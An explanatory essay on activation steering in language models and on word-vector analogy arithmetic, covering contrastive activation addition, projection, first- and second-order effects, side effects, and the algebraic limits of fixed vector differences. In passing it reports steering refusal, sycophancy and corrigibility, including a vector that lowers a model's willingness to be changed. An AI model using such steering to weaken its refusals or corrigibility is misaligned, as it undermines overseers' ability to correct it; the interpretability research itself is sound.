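# When adding and subtracting concepts inside a network is reliable enough to steer its behaviour

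## What does it mean to add or subtract a concept inside a network?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state while it runs. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To steer the model, a person adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to some of these activations. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) lists refusal, made-up facts and flattery among the behaviours that researchers have changed this way.

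Most steering vectors are made by taking a network's average activation on texts that show a trait and subtracting its average activation on texts that lack it. The resulting vector is meant to represent the trait, so adding it to the network's activations should strengthen the trait and subtracting it should weaken it. This method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. The idea of doing arithmetic with meanings is older than language models, and psychologists tested it on word analogies in 1973.

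### From text to vectors

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, breaks text generation into five steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each an ID number, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table, the embedding, replaces that ID with a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and the model adds information about the token's position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, which change its values but not how many numbers it holds. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Finally, the program picks a token,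 appends it to the text and starts again. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta that several steering studies use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write a layer in two lines, where z is the vector on entry and Norm rescales it to a standard size:

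z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

The plus signs matter for steering because each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The activation at a layer is the content of this stream for one token. Steering adds a vector to the stream, just as an ordinary layer adds its output.

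Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The seventeenth number in an activation therefore has no meaning by itself. If anything in the space has a meaning, directions do, and to compare two directions one uses the cosine:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. Whatever the vectors' lengths, the cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that unrelated concepts can lie almost at right angles in a space of thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically has a size of about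 0.016, which is one over the square root of 4,096, so a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Real activations are concentrated in part of the space, however, so the cosine expected between unrelated activations can be considerably higher.

### The parallelogram rule

Under the parallelogram rule, A is to B as C is to D when B − A + C equals D. With word vectors, woman − man + king should give queen, so that the steps from man to woman and from king to queen form opposite sides of a parallelogram. The usual test allows an inexact match by choosing the word whose vector has the highest cosine to B − A + C. Lee and colleagues report that the success rate varies widely with the choice of word vectors and questions.

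Steering uses one side of this parallelogram. It takes a difference computed from known examples and adds it to the activation on a new prompt. In a word analogy, one can look up the right answer for the fourth corner, but nobody knows what activation the model would have on the new prompt if it were more honest. As Braun notes, many nonlinear operations also separate a layer's activation from the output, so the usual check is to look at what the model then writes.

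### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA averages the difference in activations over hundreds of prompt pairs, which makes it less noisy than an earlier method that used a single pair.

1. Collect paired examples. Each pair consists of the same two-option question with two different answers. One of Braun's questions offers 100 dollars after a week (A) or 10 dollars right now (B), and the trait is a preference for immediate reward. The positive example ends in "B" and the negative one in "A".
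2. Run the model on both and record the activation h at one chosen layer, at the answer letter. Take the difference: dᵢ = h(positiveᵢ) − h(negativeᵢ).
3. Average the differences over all n pairs: v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.
4. Run the model on a new prompt and replace h with h + αv at that layer, for every token after the prompt. The number α is the steering strength. A negative α subtracts the concept.

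The two texts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so step 2 removes most of what the model represents about the question. The effect of the letter itself remains, but it cancels in step 3 if the answer that shows the trait is A in half of the questions and B in the other half.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that there were three pairs.

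| Pair | h(positive) | h(negative) | Difference d | Cosine of d with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.99 |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.60 |
| 3 | (1, 4) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.71 |

The average difference is v = (2, 1). On a new prompt with h = (1, 2), adding v at a strength of 1 gives (3, 3), a strength of 2 gives (5, 4) and a strength of −1 gives (−1, 1). No single pair has a difference equal to v. The cosines in the last column measure how closely the direction of each pair's difference matches that of v. Even if the three differences pointed in completely different directions, their average would still be a vector that one could add.

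Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at each layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects at and around layer 13. They scored each trait by the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing it, over 50 questions they had not used to build the vector. On the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, the score for corrigibility, here a willingness to let people change the model, was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at −1. But adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, slightly lowered that trait's score, from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.56. Larger strengths made the text worse, according to both human readers and the model that graded the answers.

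### Two ways to subtract

Setting α to −1 moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the concept was present in it. A different operation removes the direction altogether. If u is v rescaled to length 1, one computes

h − (h·u)u

which deletes whatever part of h lies along u and keeps the rest. In the example, (1, 2) becomes (−0.6, 1.2). So does (3, 3), which differs from it by exactly v: after projection, activations that differed only in how much of the concept they contained are identical, whereas subtraction would have kept them the same distance apart.

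*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this projection is a special case of LEACE, a method that changes activations as little as possible while preventing linear predictors from recovering a concept from them. The two are equivalent when the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. A transformer's raw activations may not meet these conditions. Subtracting twice the projection, h − 2(h·u)u, reverses the activation's component along u and swaps the concept for its opposite. Either operation can be built into the weights, so that it adds no computation at run time.

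### Why adding a vector changes behaviour

Let s be a behaviour score, any number that one can compute from the model's output, such as the logit of the honest answer minus the logit of the dishonest one. The layers above the point of steering turn h into s by a complicated function, but over short distances a smooth function is nearly straight:

s(h + αv) ≈ s(h) + α v·∇s

The gradient ∇s lists how fast s rises as each number in h increases. Suppose it is (0.5, 0.2) at h = (1, 2). With v = (2, 1), v·∇s = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, so each unit of strength α should raise the score by 1.2. The accuracy of this approximation depends on v, h and α.

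Adding v changes s at first order only if v has some component along the gradient ∇s. If the gradient is (1, −2), v·∇s is zero and adding v has no first-order effect, however clearly v separates the positive examples from the negative ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports real cases where a concept was present at a layer but did not line up with the model's output, and steering had no effect until late layers.

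The same algebra limits what we can infer from a successful vector. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) observe that adding to v any direction that doesn't affect the later layers' output gives a different vector with the same first-order effect. When they added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to v, classifier scores for the steered text barely changed across five traits and two models. This is a weak test because a vector of length 1 may be short compared with v, and a random direction overlaps little with the gradient anyway. But the algebra alone shows that a vector that makes a model write more formally need not be the direction in which the model represents formality.

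The gradient also depends on the activation h, which differs from prompt to prompt. If the gradient at another prompt were (−0.3, 0.2), the same v would lower the score by 0.4 per unit. Skifstad and colleagues compared the derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input at different activations, and found strong correlations within the same layer across several models, which is a reason to expect some stability. But a vector added at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat still has 19 layers to pass through, and small differences at each can multiply.

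The strength must be small enough for the straight line to hold. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out the error for a related operation, activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from another prompt. Their formula carries over if the change to the activation is αv:

s(h + αv) − s(h) = α v·∇s + ½ α² vᵀHv + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with h. The first term grows with α and the second with α², so the second eventually becomes larger. If vᵀHv is −0.8 in the running example and we ignore the remainder, a strength of 1 raises the score by 0.8 instead of the predicted 1.2. The gain peaks at 0.9 at a strength of 1.5 and falls to zero at a strength of 3. Zhang and Wang propose using the size of the second term relative to the first as a warning sign. When this ratio is well below 1,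 one can trust the first-order estimate, and when it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. They also found that most of the curvature comes from the network downstream of the changed component and can hardly be predicted from the curvature at the component itself. The safe range of α is therefore hard to determine from the layer where one adds the vector.

Part of the bend comes from the choice of score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the logits are exactly linear in α. Even in this model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as α grows and then falls, because probabilities must sum to 1 and a few tokens end up with nearly all the probability. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, so there is a middle range of α where steering favours the concept and the text remains varied. Experiments on eleven language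 models supported the theory.

The strength α is meaningful only relative to the length of v. Doubling v and halving α gives the same intervention, so readers can compare a strength of 2 in one study with a strength of 2 in another only if they know the lengths of both vectors.

### Three claims that often run together

"Adding honesty" to a model can mean three things. First, it can mean that every difference dᵢ between honest and dishonest examples points roughly along v, which one can check from activations alone, without steering. Second, it can mean that adding v increases the intended behaviour, which requires v·∇s to be positive at the activations where one steers. Third, it can mean that adding v changes no other behaviour, which requires v·∇t to be close to zero for every other behaviour score t.

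None of these implies the others. Three pairs with identical differences of (2, 1) would agree perfectly, but with a gradient of (1, −2) the vector would still have no effect at first order. The pairs in the table above agree only moderately, yet v raises the score s by 1.2 per unit where the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). If a politeness score has the gradient (0.1, 0.6) at the same activation, it also rises, by 0.8 per unit, and someone measuring only s would miss this. Braun similarly splits the linear representation hypothesis into properties of increasing strength. These include that a direction stays the same across contexts, that distance along it tracks the strength of the feature, and that different features have directions at right angles. He considers it almost certainly false that all features meet all of these conditions, though some meet them well enough to steer.

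The claims also need different evidence. The corrigibility scores support the second claim for one trait in one model. For the third, Panickssery and colleagues tested the steered model on ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and saw no significant effect. But a knowledge test can miss a change in tone, caution or length. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour significantly shifted another in 33 to 50% of the pairs they tested.

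## How well did the parallelogram rule work on words?

Most people agree on the answer to a simple word analogy, so researchers can count how often B − A + C gives that answer. Psychologists did this in 1973 with animal names, and computational linguists returned to the idea in 2013 with vectors learned from text. The rule worked very well for some relations and hardly at all for others, and some of its success came from the way researchers scored it.

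### Animals on a map

*A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (Rumelhart and Abrahamson, 1973) started from a map of 30 mammals. Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different each pair of animals was, from 0 (identical) to 10 (maximally different). A computer program then positioned the animals so that the distances between them fitted these ratings, and three dimensions were enough for a reasonable fit. The dimensions correspond roughly to size, ferocity and humanness.

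On such a map, the ideal answer to an analogy is the point C + B − A. Usually no animal is exactly at that point, so Rumelhart and Abrahamson predicted that people would prefer the animals nearest to it. They drew animals at random to make 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to chimpanzee, cow, rabbit or sheep". One option was always within 0.5 units of the ideal point (a unit is about the distance from deer to elephant), and the other three were progressively further away. When 35 students ranked the options, they put the closest one first 70.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They put the most distant one first less than 5% of the time.

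A formula with one adjustable number, k, predicted the first choices in more detail. If option i lies at distance dᵢ from the ideal point, then

P(i) = exp(−k dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−k dⱼ)

The best fit was k = 2.9, which gives options at distances of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 about a 77%, 18%, 4% and 1% chance of being chosen. The correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of students choosing each option was 0.933.

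These results alone don't show whether the students used the relation at all, since they might have picked animals similar to C. To address this, the second experiment used pairs of problems that share an ideal point but no animals, such as "gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" If only the ideal point matters, students should choose among the same four options in the same way for both problems. They mostly did, but the differences were larger than chance would explain (χ² = 109.7 with 60 degrees of freedom). Rumelhart and Abrahamson noted that leaving out the two worst comparisons lowers χ² to 84.0 with 54 degrees of freedom. Chance would still produce a value that high less than 1% of the time, so the rule is only a good approximation here.

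They also used analogies to teach 25 students three invented animals. A "bof", for example, belonged at an empty spot on the map between elephant and camel. The students then rated how much each invented animal differed from the 30 real ones, and their ratings correlated with the map distances at between 0.90 and 0.95.

Mammals are a favourable case because they all belong to one class and differ along the same few attributes. Rumelhart and Abrahamson asked where the word "animal" would go on the map, and concluded that such a space can't represent every kind of relation. Choosing among four well-separated options is also easier than coming up with an answer. People follow the rule less closely when they have to supply the fourth word. But Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* that the rule still predicts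 which answers people judge to be good.

### From 30 animals to a whole vocabulary

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, trace the modern version of the rule to Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013). Mikolov and his colleagues took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news without any human ratings of similarity. Each of the 82,000 words in the vocabulary had one vector, and the answer was the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the vector the rule produced.

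Their main test covered grammatical relations between forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs. The best vectors, with 1,600 numbers each, gave the right word for 39.6% of the questions (62.2% for verbs, 29.2% for nouns and 23.9% for adjectives). That is far better than guessing, which would succeed in a small fraction of a percent of cases. But guessing is a weak baseline, and later critics showed that methods that don't use the relation can also do much better than guessing.

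Mikolov and other colleagues soon published word2vec, a faster way to learn word vectors, along with a larger set of questions called the Google analogy test set. Its 19,544 questions cover 14 relations, including capitals and countries, currencies, plurals and comparatives. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) scored 80.4% on this test set with GloVe, which fits word vectors to counts of which words occur near each other.

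McGregor, Purver and Wiggins (2016), in *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy*, report that word2vec completes "fast is to faster as big is to" with "bigger", but completes "elephant is to mouse as big is to" with "huge". They point out that opposites occur in much the same contexts, so a model that learns from neighbouring words has little information about whether to move from "big" towards "small" or towards something even bigger.

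### Barring the input words

Programs that solve analogies usually exclude A, B and C from the possible answers. Suppose that word vectors had only two numbers, with man at (1, 1), woman at (1, 1.4), king at (5, 1) and queen at (5, 2). Then

king − man + woman = (5, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 1.4) = (5, 1.4)

This point is closer to king, at a distance of 0.4, than to queen, at 0.6. Cosine similarity also ranks king first, at 0.997 to queen's 0.994. The program returns "queen" only because it is not allowed to return "king".

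With real word vectors, the word nearest to B − A + C is usually C itself. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the Google questions without excluding any words, on word2vec vectors he had trained on Wikipedia and other web text. The nearest word was C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%. When Rogers and colleagues stopped excluding words on a harder test with GloVe vectors, accuracy fell from 26.1% to 6.0%. They conclude that the difference between A and B is typically too small to move the result closer to another word than to C.

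Barring the three words in the question from the answers is defensible because, as Linzen acknowledges, a person solving an analogy would also rule them out. But a program with this rule built in gets part of its score from the rule, so the score is weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors. Barring can also exclude the right answer. The answer to "Snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", but the program can't give it because "white" is in the question.

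The example with king and queen fails only because the step from man to woman is shorter than the step from king to queen, 0.4 against 1. Both steps point straight up, so their cosine is exactly 1. Multiplying the shorter step by anything over 1.25 would put the sum nearer to queen than to king. Analogy tests fix this multiplier at 1, but someone steering a language model can choose it by setting the steering strength.

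Steering has no barring rule, since the later layers process whatever sum they receive, but it also doesn't need to reach a particular point. A step too short to get from king to queen could still raise a behaviour score if it has a component along the gradient. The 93% figure therefore counts against the claim that analogy scores measure consistent differences, but it is much weaker evidence against steering.

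### Scores without the relation

Once the program excludes man, woman and king from our four-word vocabulary, only queen is left, so it would be the answer whatever vector we added to king. Something similar happens in a real vocabulary if D is the nearest neighbour of C, as "screaming" may be of "scream".

To measure how much this contributes, Linzen compared the full rule with simpler ones that also exclude the input words. One ignores A and picks the word nearest to B + C. Another ignores A and B and picks the nearest neighbour of C, so it uses no information about the relation. He used three sets of vectors, which differed in how many neighbouring words the training considered.

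| Neighbouring words on each side | Accuracy of the full rule | Ignoring A | Ignoring A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The full rule beat these baselines for every relation, so the difference between A and B carries information, but how much it adds varies a lot. The vectors in the top row have the lowest overall accuracy (first column) but gain the most from the difference, so by this measure their differences are the most consistent.

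Plurals are the most extreme case. The nearest neighbour of the singular noun was the right answer 70% of the time, and the full rule improved on this by only about ten points. When Linzen subtracted the difference instead of adding it, computing C − (B − A), he still got 45% of the plurals right. A high score on plurals mostly means that singular and plural nouns lie close together.

He also reversed the questions. If "debug is to debugging as scream is to screaming" holds because the two differences match, then "debugging is to debug as screaming is to scream" should be just as easy, since the differences only change sign. Accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. The largest drop, from 0.69 to 0.17, was for American cities and their states, where the reversed question has no single right answer because a state has many cities. The fall from 0.90 to 0.53 for well-known capitals and their countries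 is harder to explain, because each country in the set has one capital. Across the relations, the change in the full rule's accuracy closely followed the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, with a correlation of 0.72. The score therefore depends heavily on how many other words lie close to C.

### A more balanced test

The Google set covers few kinds of relation, and very unevenly. Gladkova and colleagues point out that two categories about capitals and countries supply 56.72% of the semantic questions. They built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 99,200 questions covering 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each relation. Ten relations come from each of four types: inflection, derivation (building new words with prefixes and suffixes), dictionary relations such as synonymy, and knowledge about the world.

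The GloVe vectors that had scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS. Strict marking probably doesn't explain the drop, since BATS accepts several answers where more than one is right. A follow-up paper, *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), broke down the accuracy of GloVe vectors by type of analogy. The last column is for a variant that uses the average difference over many example pairs instead of the difference from one pair.

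| Type of relation | Example | One pair | Average of many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | strong : stronger | 59.9% | 68.8% |
| World knowledge | Athens : Greece | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Dictionary relations | sofa : couch | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| Derivation | able : unable | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| All | | 28.1% | 34.4% |

Accuracy also varied widely within these four types. Using another kind of word vector, made by compressing a table of word counts, Gladkova and colleagues found 77% accuracy for countries and capitals but 0% for animals and their shelters (fox and den), though both count as world knowledge. Accuracy was 71% for regular plurals but only 25% for pairs of male and female words such as actor and actress, the relation in the famous king and queen example. The highest accuracy among the dictionary relations was 33%, for opposites with no middle ground, such as up and down.

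A typical error was to answer "cherry is to red as potato is to what?" with "potatoes". The program is not allowed to return "potato", so it returns the next nearest word. Gladkova and colleagues suggest also barring other forms of the input words. This would probably raise the score, but the score would then depend even more on the program's exclusions and less on the vectors.

### Distance and irregularity

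Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by how similar the vectors of C and D already were. When the cosine between them was below 0.1, the rule found D in 1.3% of cases. Accuracy was 17.3% for cosines between 0.4 and 0.5, 77.3% between 0.7 and 0.8, and 85.5% between 0.8 and 0.9. Word2vec vectors showed almost the same pattern.

This pattern has two possible explanations. One is that nearby answers, such as plurals, are easy to find even without the relation. The other is that an imperfect match between the two differences causes a larger error when the answer is far away. An error of 20% puts the sum 0.2 units off if the difference has length 1, but 1 unit off if it has length 5. The pattern alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

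In another example, they tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten different pairs of verbs with and without "re-". Adding the difference between "apply" and "reapply" worked. The difference between "acquire" and "reacquire" led to "fiancée", the one between "tell" and "retell" to "betrothed", and several others to "marries" or "marrying". The starting word and the right answer, and therefore the distance between them, were the same every time, so the differences between the example pairs must have varied. Ten pairs printed as an illustration don't give a success rate, but they show that even a very regular prefix doesn't correspond to one fixed vector. "Remarry" often scored only slightly lower than the wrong answer. With "engage" and "reengage", the wrong answer had a cosine of 0.52 and "remarry" had 0.51.

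Any single word pair has its own peculiarities. Drozd and colleagues mention that Queen is also a band, so the word "queen" turns up in contexts where "king" doesn't. Averaging over many pairs cancels such peculiarities, which is also why contrastive activation addition averages differences. On BATS, averaging added 13.3 points for world knowledge and 8.9 for inflection, but only 2.1 for dictionary relations and 1.0 for derivation. It helped most where a single pair already worked fairly often, and it helps little where the pairs' differences have little in common.

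Plots of word vectors often make the differences between them look more regular than they are. Schluter (2018) warns in *The word analogy testing caveat* against using plots made with principal component analysis as evidence, because the method reduces the vectors to the two or three directions in which they vary most. Suppose two 300-dimensional difference vectors look identical in a two-dimensional plot, where both have a length of 1. If each also has unrelated entries of about 0.1 in the other 298 dimensions, the cosine between them is only about 0.25.

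Schluter argues more broadly that, given the assumptions behind the systems that produce word vectors, analogy questions remain "tests over randomness". This seems too strong for inflection, where the parallelogram rule often works and beats baselines that ignore the relation. It is more plausible for relations where the rule scores near zero.

### Other ways of scoring

If all vectors have length 1, choosing the word nearest to B − A + C is the same as choosing the D with the highest value of

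cos(D, B) − cos(D, A) + cos(D, C)

The rule therefore looks for a word that is similar to B and C but dissimilar to A. One large term can decide the sum, and the word C always has one, since its cosine with itself is 1. Levy and Goldberg proposed in 2014 to multiply and divide instead, in a score called 3CosMul:

cos(D, B) × cos(D, C) / (cos(D, A) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Take some invented cosines for the question "man is to woman as king is to what?"

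| Candidate | Cosine with woman | Cosine with king | Cosine with man | Sum | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| queen | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The sum gives king a high score because king matches itself perfectly. In the product, that match can't make up for king's low similarity to woman, so queen scores highest even when no words are excluded.

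3CosMul partly fixed the problem. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) tested both methods on the Google set, using vectors that Google had trained on news text. When the input words were excluded as answers, the two scored almost the same, with 0.74 for the sum and 0.75 for 3CosMul. When they were allowed, the sum fell to 0.21 and 3CosMul to 0.47. On BATS, Rogers and colleagues found that allowing the input words cut 3CosMul's score from 26.7% to 15.0%, still well above the sum's 6.0%. This improvement doesn't carry over to steering, because 3CosMul only ranks existing words and doesn't produce a vector to add.

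One could also ignore length and choose the D for which D − C points most nearly in the same direction as B − A. This would find queen in the example with two numbers per word, but it does badly in practice. With the same GloVe vectors, Drozd and colleagues measured 7.5% accuracy on BATS, against 28.1% for the usual rule, and 33.5% against 79.6% on the Google set. Because D doesn't have to be close to C, any distant word in roughly the right direction can be chosen. Much of the usual rule's accuracy evidently comes from favouring words close to C.

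Their own method, LRCos, does not use vector differences. It trains a classifier to recognise the kind of word wanted, such as words for women, and multiplies the classifier's probability by the candidate's similarity to C. Given "king", it looks for a word for a woman that is similar to "king". In the tests by Rogers and colleagues, LRCos scored 44.3% on BATS with the input words excluded as answers and 44.7% with them allowed, so excluding them made little difference. Word vectors contain information about many relations that a fixed difference fails to retrieve. A failed analogy is therefore poor evidence that a concept is missing from a network's vectors.

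### Doctors, nurses and programmers

Analogies also became a popular way to show that word vectors contain social prejudice. The best-known example is in the title of a 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* Another is "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse".

Nissim and colleagues point out that the standard programs can't answer "he is to doctor as she is to" with "doctor", because they exclude words that appear in the question. When the researchers allowed those words, the answer changed from "nurse" to "doctor", and the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The stereotyped answers had been the nearest words left after the exclusion. The answers changed in this way with both the sum and 3CosMul.

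The same objection applies to the examples that make the rule look good. When the input words are allowed as answers, "man is to king as woman is to" often gives "king". If "homemaker" is an artefact of barring the input words, so is "queen", and one can't dismiss the first while offering the second as proof that networks do arithmetic with gender. Both answers still carry some information. For example, the runner-up was "homemaker" rather than the name of another technical job. Nissim and colleagues stress that word vectors do encode human biases, which other methods have measured, but they argue that analogies are a bad way to measure them.

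The problem gets worse when researchers are free to choose which examples to report. Nissim and colleagues examined three versions of a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. In the first version, the researchers had accidentally run their queries backwards, but still found examples of the bias they expected by looking further down the list of candidates. When Nissim and colleagues repeated the queries from a later version, one of the reported words ranked 7,172nd on average.

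### What to compare and what to report

Linzen recommends publishing the nearest-neighbour baseline's score alongside any analogy score, and possibly the score of the baseline that ignores only A. Without a baseline, the 70% on plurals would look like strong evidence for a plural direction. The equivalent check for a steering vector is to add other vectors of the same length that are unrelated to the trait and measure how far the behaviour score moves. If it moves about as much, the original result is weak evidence that the effect came from the concept.

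Separate scores for each relation matter as much. Drozd and colleagues calculated GloVe's accuracy on the Google set in two ways, and got 79.6% when every question counted equally but 67.8% when every relation counted equally. The first figure is higher because the set has many questions about capitals, which are among the easier ones. Averages can also make quite different vectors look alike. Linzen's vectors trained with two neighbouring words on each side and those trained with ten differed by only 0.05 overall. But on verb forms such as "decrease" and "decreases", the two-word vectors scored 0.70 and the ten-word vectors 0.44, while on cities and states the two-word vectors scored 0.42 and the ten-word vectors 0.68. An average over several traits would similarly have hidden that, in Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector worked as intended but adding the sycophancy vector did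 not.

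## Which relations can a fixed difference not capture?

Better vectors might fix some of the analogies that word vectors get wrong. Other analogies can't work exactly with any vectors, regardless of the training text or the number of dimensions, because the relation itself conflicts with the rules of addition. A few lines of algebra are enough to identify these relations.

### Relations that conflict with addition

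Suppose that one vector r stood for "opposite", so that adding it to any word gave the word's opposite. If a is the vector for "hot" and b the vector for "cold", then

b = a + r and a = b + r

If adding a fixed difference r turned any word's vector into that of its opposite, the vectors a for "hot" and b for "cold" would satisfy b = a + r and a = b + r. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a = a + 2r, so r = 0 and "hot" and "cold" would have the same vector. The same argument applies to every relation that holds in both directions, such as being synonyms or being married.

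Longer loops have the same problem. If r stands for "the next day", seven steps from Monday lead back to Monday, so 7r = 0 and again r = 0. Dai (2020), in *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*, proves this for any relation that returns to its start after a fixed number of steps, including the months (12) and the hours of the day (24). Dai adds that fixing only the vector's direction and letting its length vary doesn't help. If the seven steps are s₁r, s₂r and so on, with every multiplier positive, their sum is still zero only if r is zero, so using a different steering strength for each day would not close the loop.

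Shared answers cause a different conflict. France and Germany both use the euro, so a vector r for "currency" would have to satisfy

France + r = euro = Germany + r

which makes France and Germany the same point. In the other direction, if India + r had to equal both "Hindi" and "Malayalam", the two languages would coincide.

Addition also ignores order. If m meant "mother of" and f meant "father of", the mother's father and father's mother of a person at a would both be at a + m + f. Dai's example is travel on a globe, where going ten miles east and then ten miles north doesn't lead to quite the same place as going north first.

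Such relations also cause trouble for TransE, a method that, unlike word vectors, is trained to represent relations as fixed differences. It learns from databases of facts such as (France, currency, euro), adjusting the vectors so that the first item plus the relation lands on the second item. *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Multiple Relation Projections* (2018) describes TransE as working well when each item has one partner, and failing when several items share a partner. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) points out that TransE represents any symmetric relation by a zero vector, which pushes the related items towards each other.

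### Relations that escape

A fixed difference r can represent a single relation exactly if each item has at most one partner in each direction and no series of steps returns to its start. The items then form separate chains, and each chain can be placed on its own line parallel to r, with neighbouring members one r apart. Singular and plural nouns, for example, form chains of two. The reverse relation is then −r, and one can combine relations by adding their vectors, as long as their order doesn't matter.

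However, training may not produce this solution. Adding "re-" to a verb meets both conditions, but the difference between the forms with and without it varied a good deal from one verb to another.

Steering usually requires something easier than finding opposites. An honesty vector is meant to make the model more honest, and someone who wants less honesty subtracts it. Likewise, adding one vector can lead from "hot" to "cold", and subtracting it can lead back. The proof only rules out a vector that reverses whichever concept is present without anyone first choosing the sign.

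### Why the rule can still come close

These proofs assume that the sum has to land exactly on the answer. Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance Of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, show that TransE can represent a symmetric relation with a nonzero r if near misses count. Suppose that any point within a distance γ of the answer is good enough, and let u = a − b. Adding r works in both directions if

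|u + r| ≤ γ and |u − r| ≤ γ

Squaring both and adding them gives |u|² + |r|² ≤ γ². So γ must be larger than both the length of r and the distance between the two words, which means "hot" already counts as close enough to "cold" without adding r. A program can still get opposites right this way, but it succeeds because the two words are close, which was also largely why it succeeded with plurals.

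Other relations can score well on an analogy test even though no fixed vector captures them exactly. If the days from Monday to Sunday lie one unit apart on a straight line, adding a one-unit step gives the correct next day for every day except Sunday. If France and Germany are one unit apart, adding the same vector r to both gives two points that are also one unit apart, so at least one of them misses the euro by half a unit or more. Both answers are still correct if no other currency is closer.

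The choice of examples matters here, because averaging over a complete loop always gives zero:

(Tuesday − Monday) + (Wednesday − Tuesday) + … + (Monday − Sunday) = 0

Contrastive activation addition averages the differences between paired examples. If the examples for "next day" covered the whole week, these differences would cancel and the average would be zero, wherever the network places the days. The same would happen for "opposite" if the examples included every pair in both orders. Leaving out the step from Sunday to Monday gives a nonzero vector, which is exactly one day long if the days are evenly spaced in order along a straight line.

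### Operations other than addition

Rotation can represent relations that loop, such as the next day of the week. Turning a point by a seventh of a full circle, about 51 degrees, returns it to its start after seven steps. Dai suggests rotation for cyclic relations, and it suits weekdays if they lie on a circle, as they roughly do in some language models. RotatE, the method of Sun and colleagues, treats each vector as a list of points in a plane and turns each point by an angle that depends on the relation. Half turns represent symmetric relations. But a rotation never merges two points, so it can't map both France and Germany to the euro.

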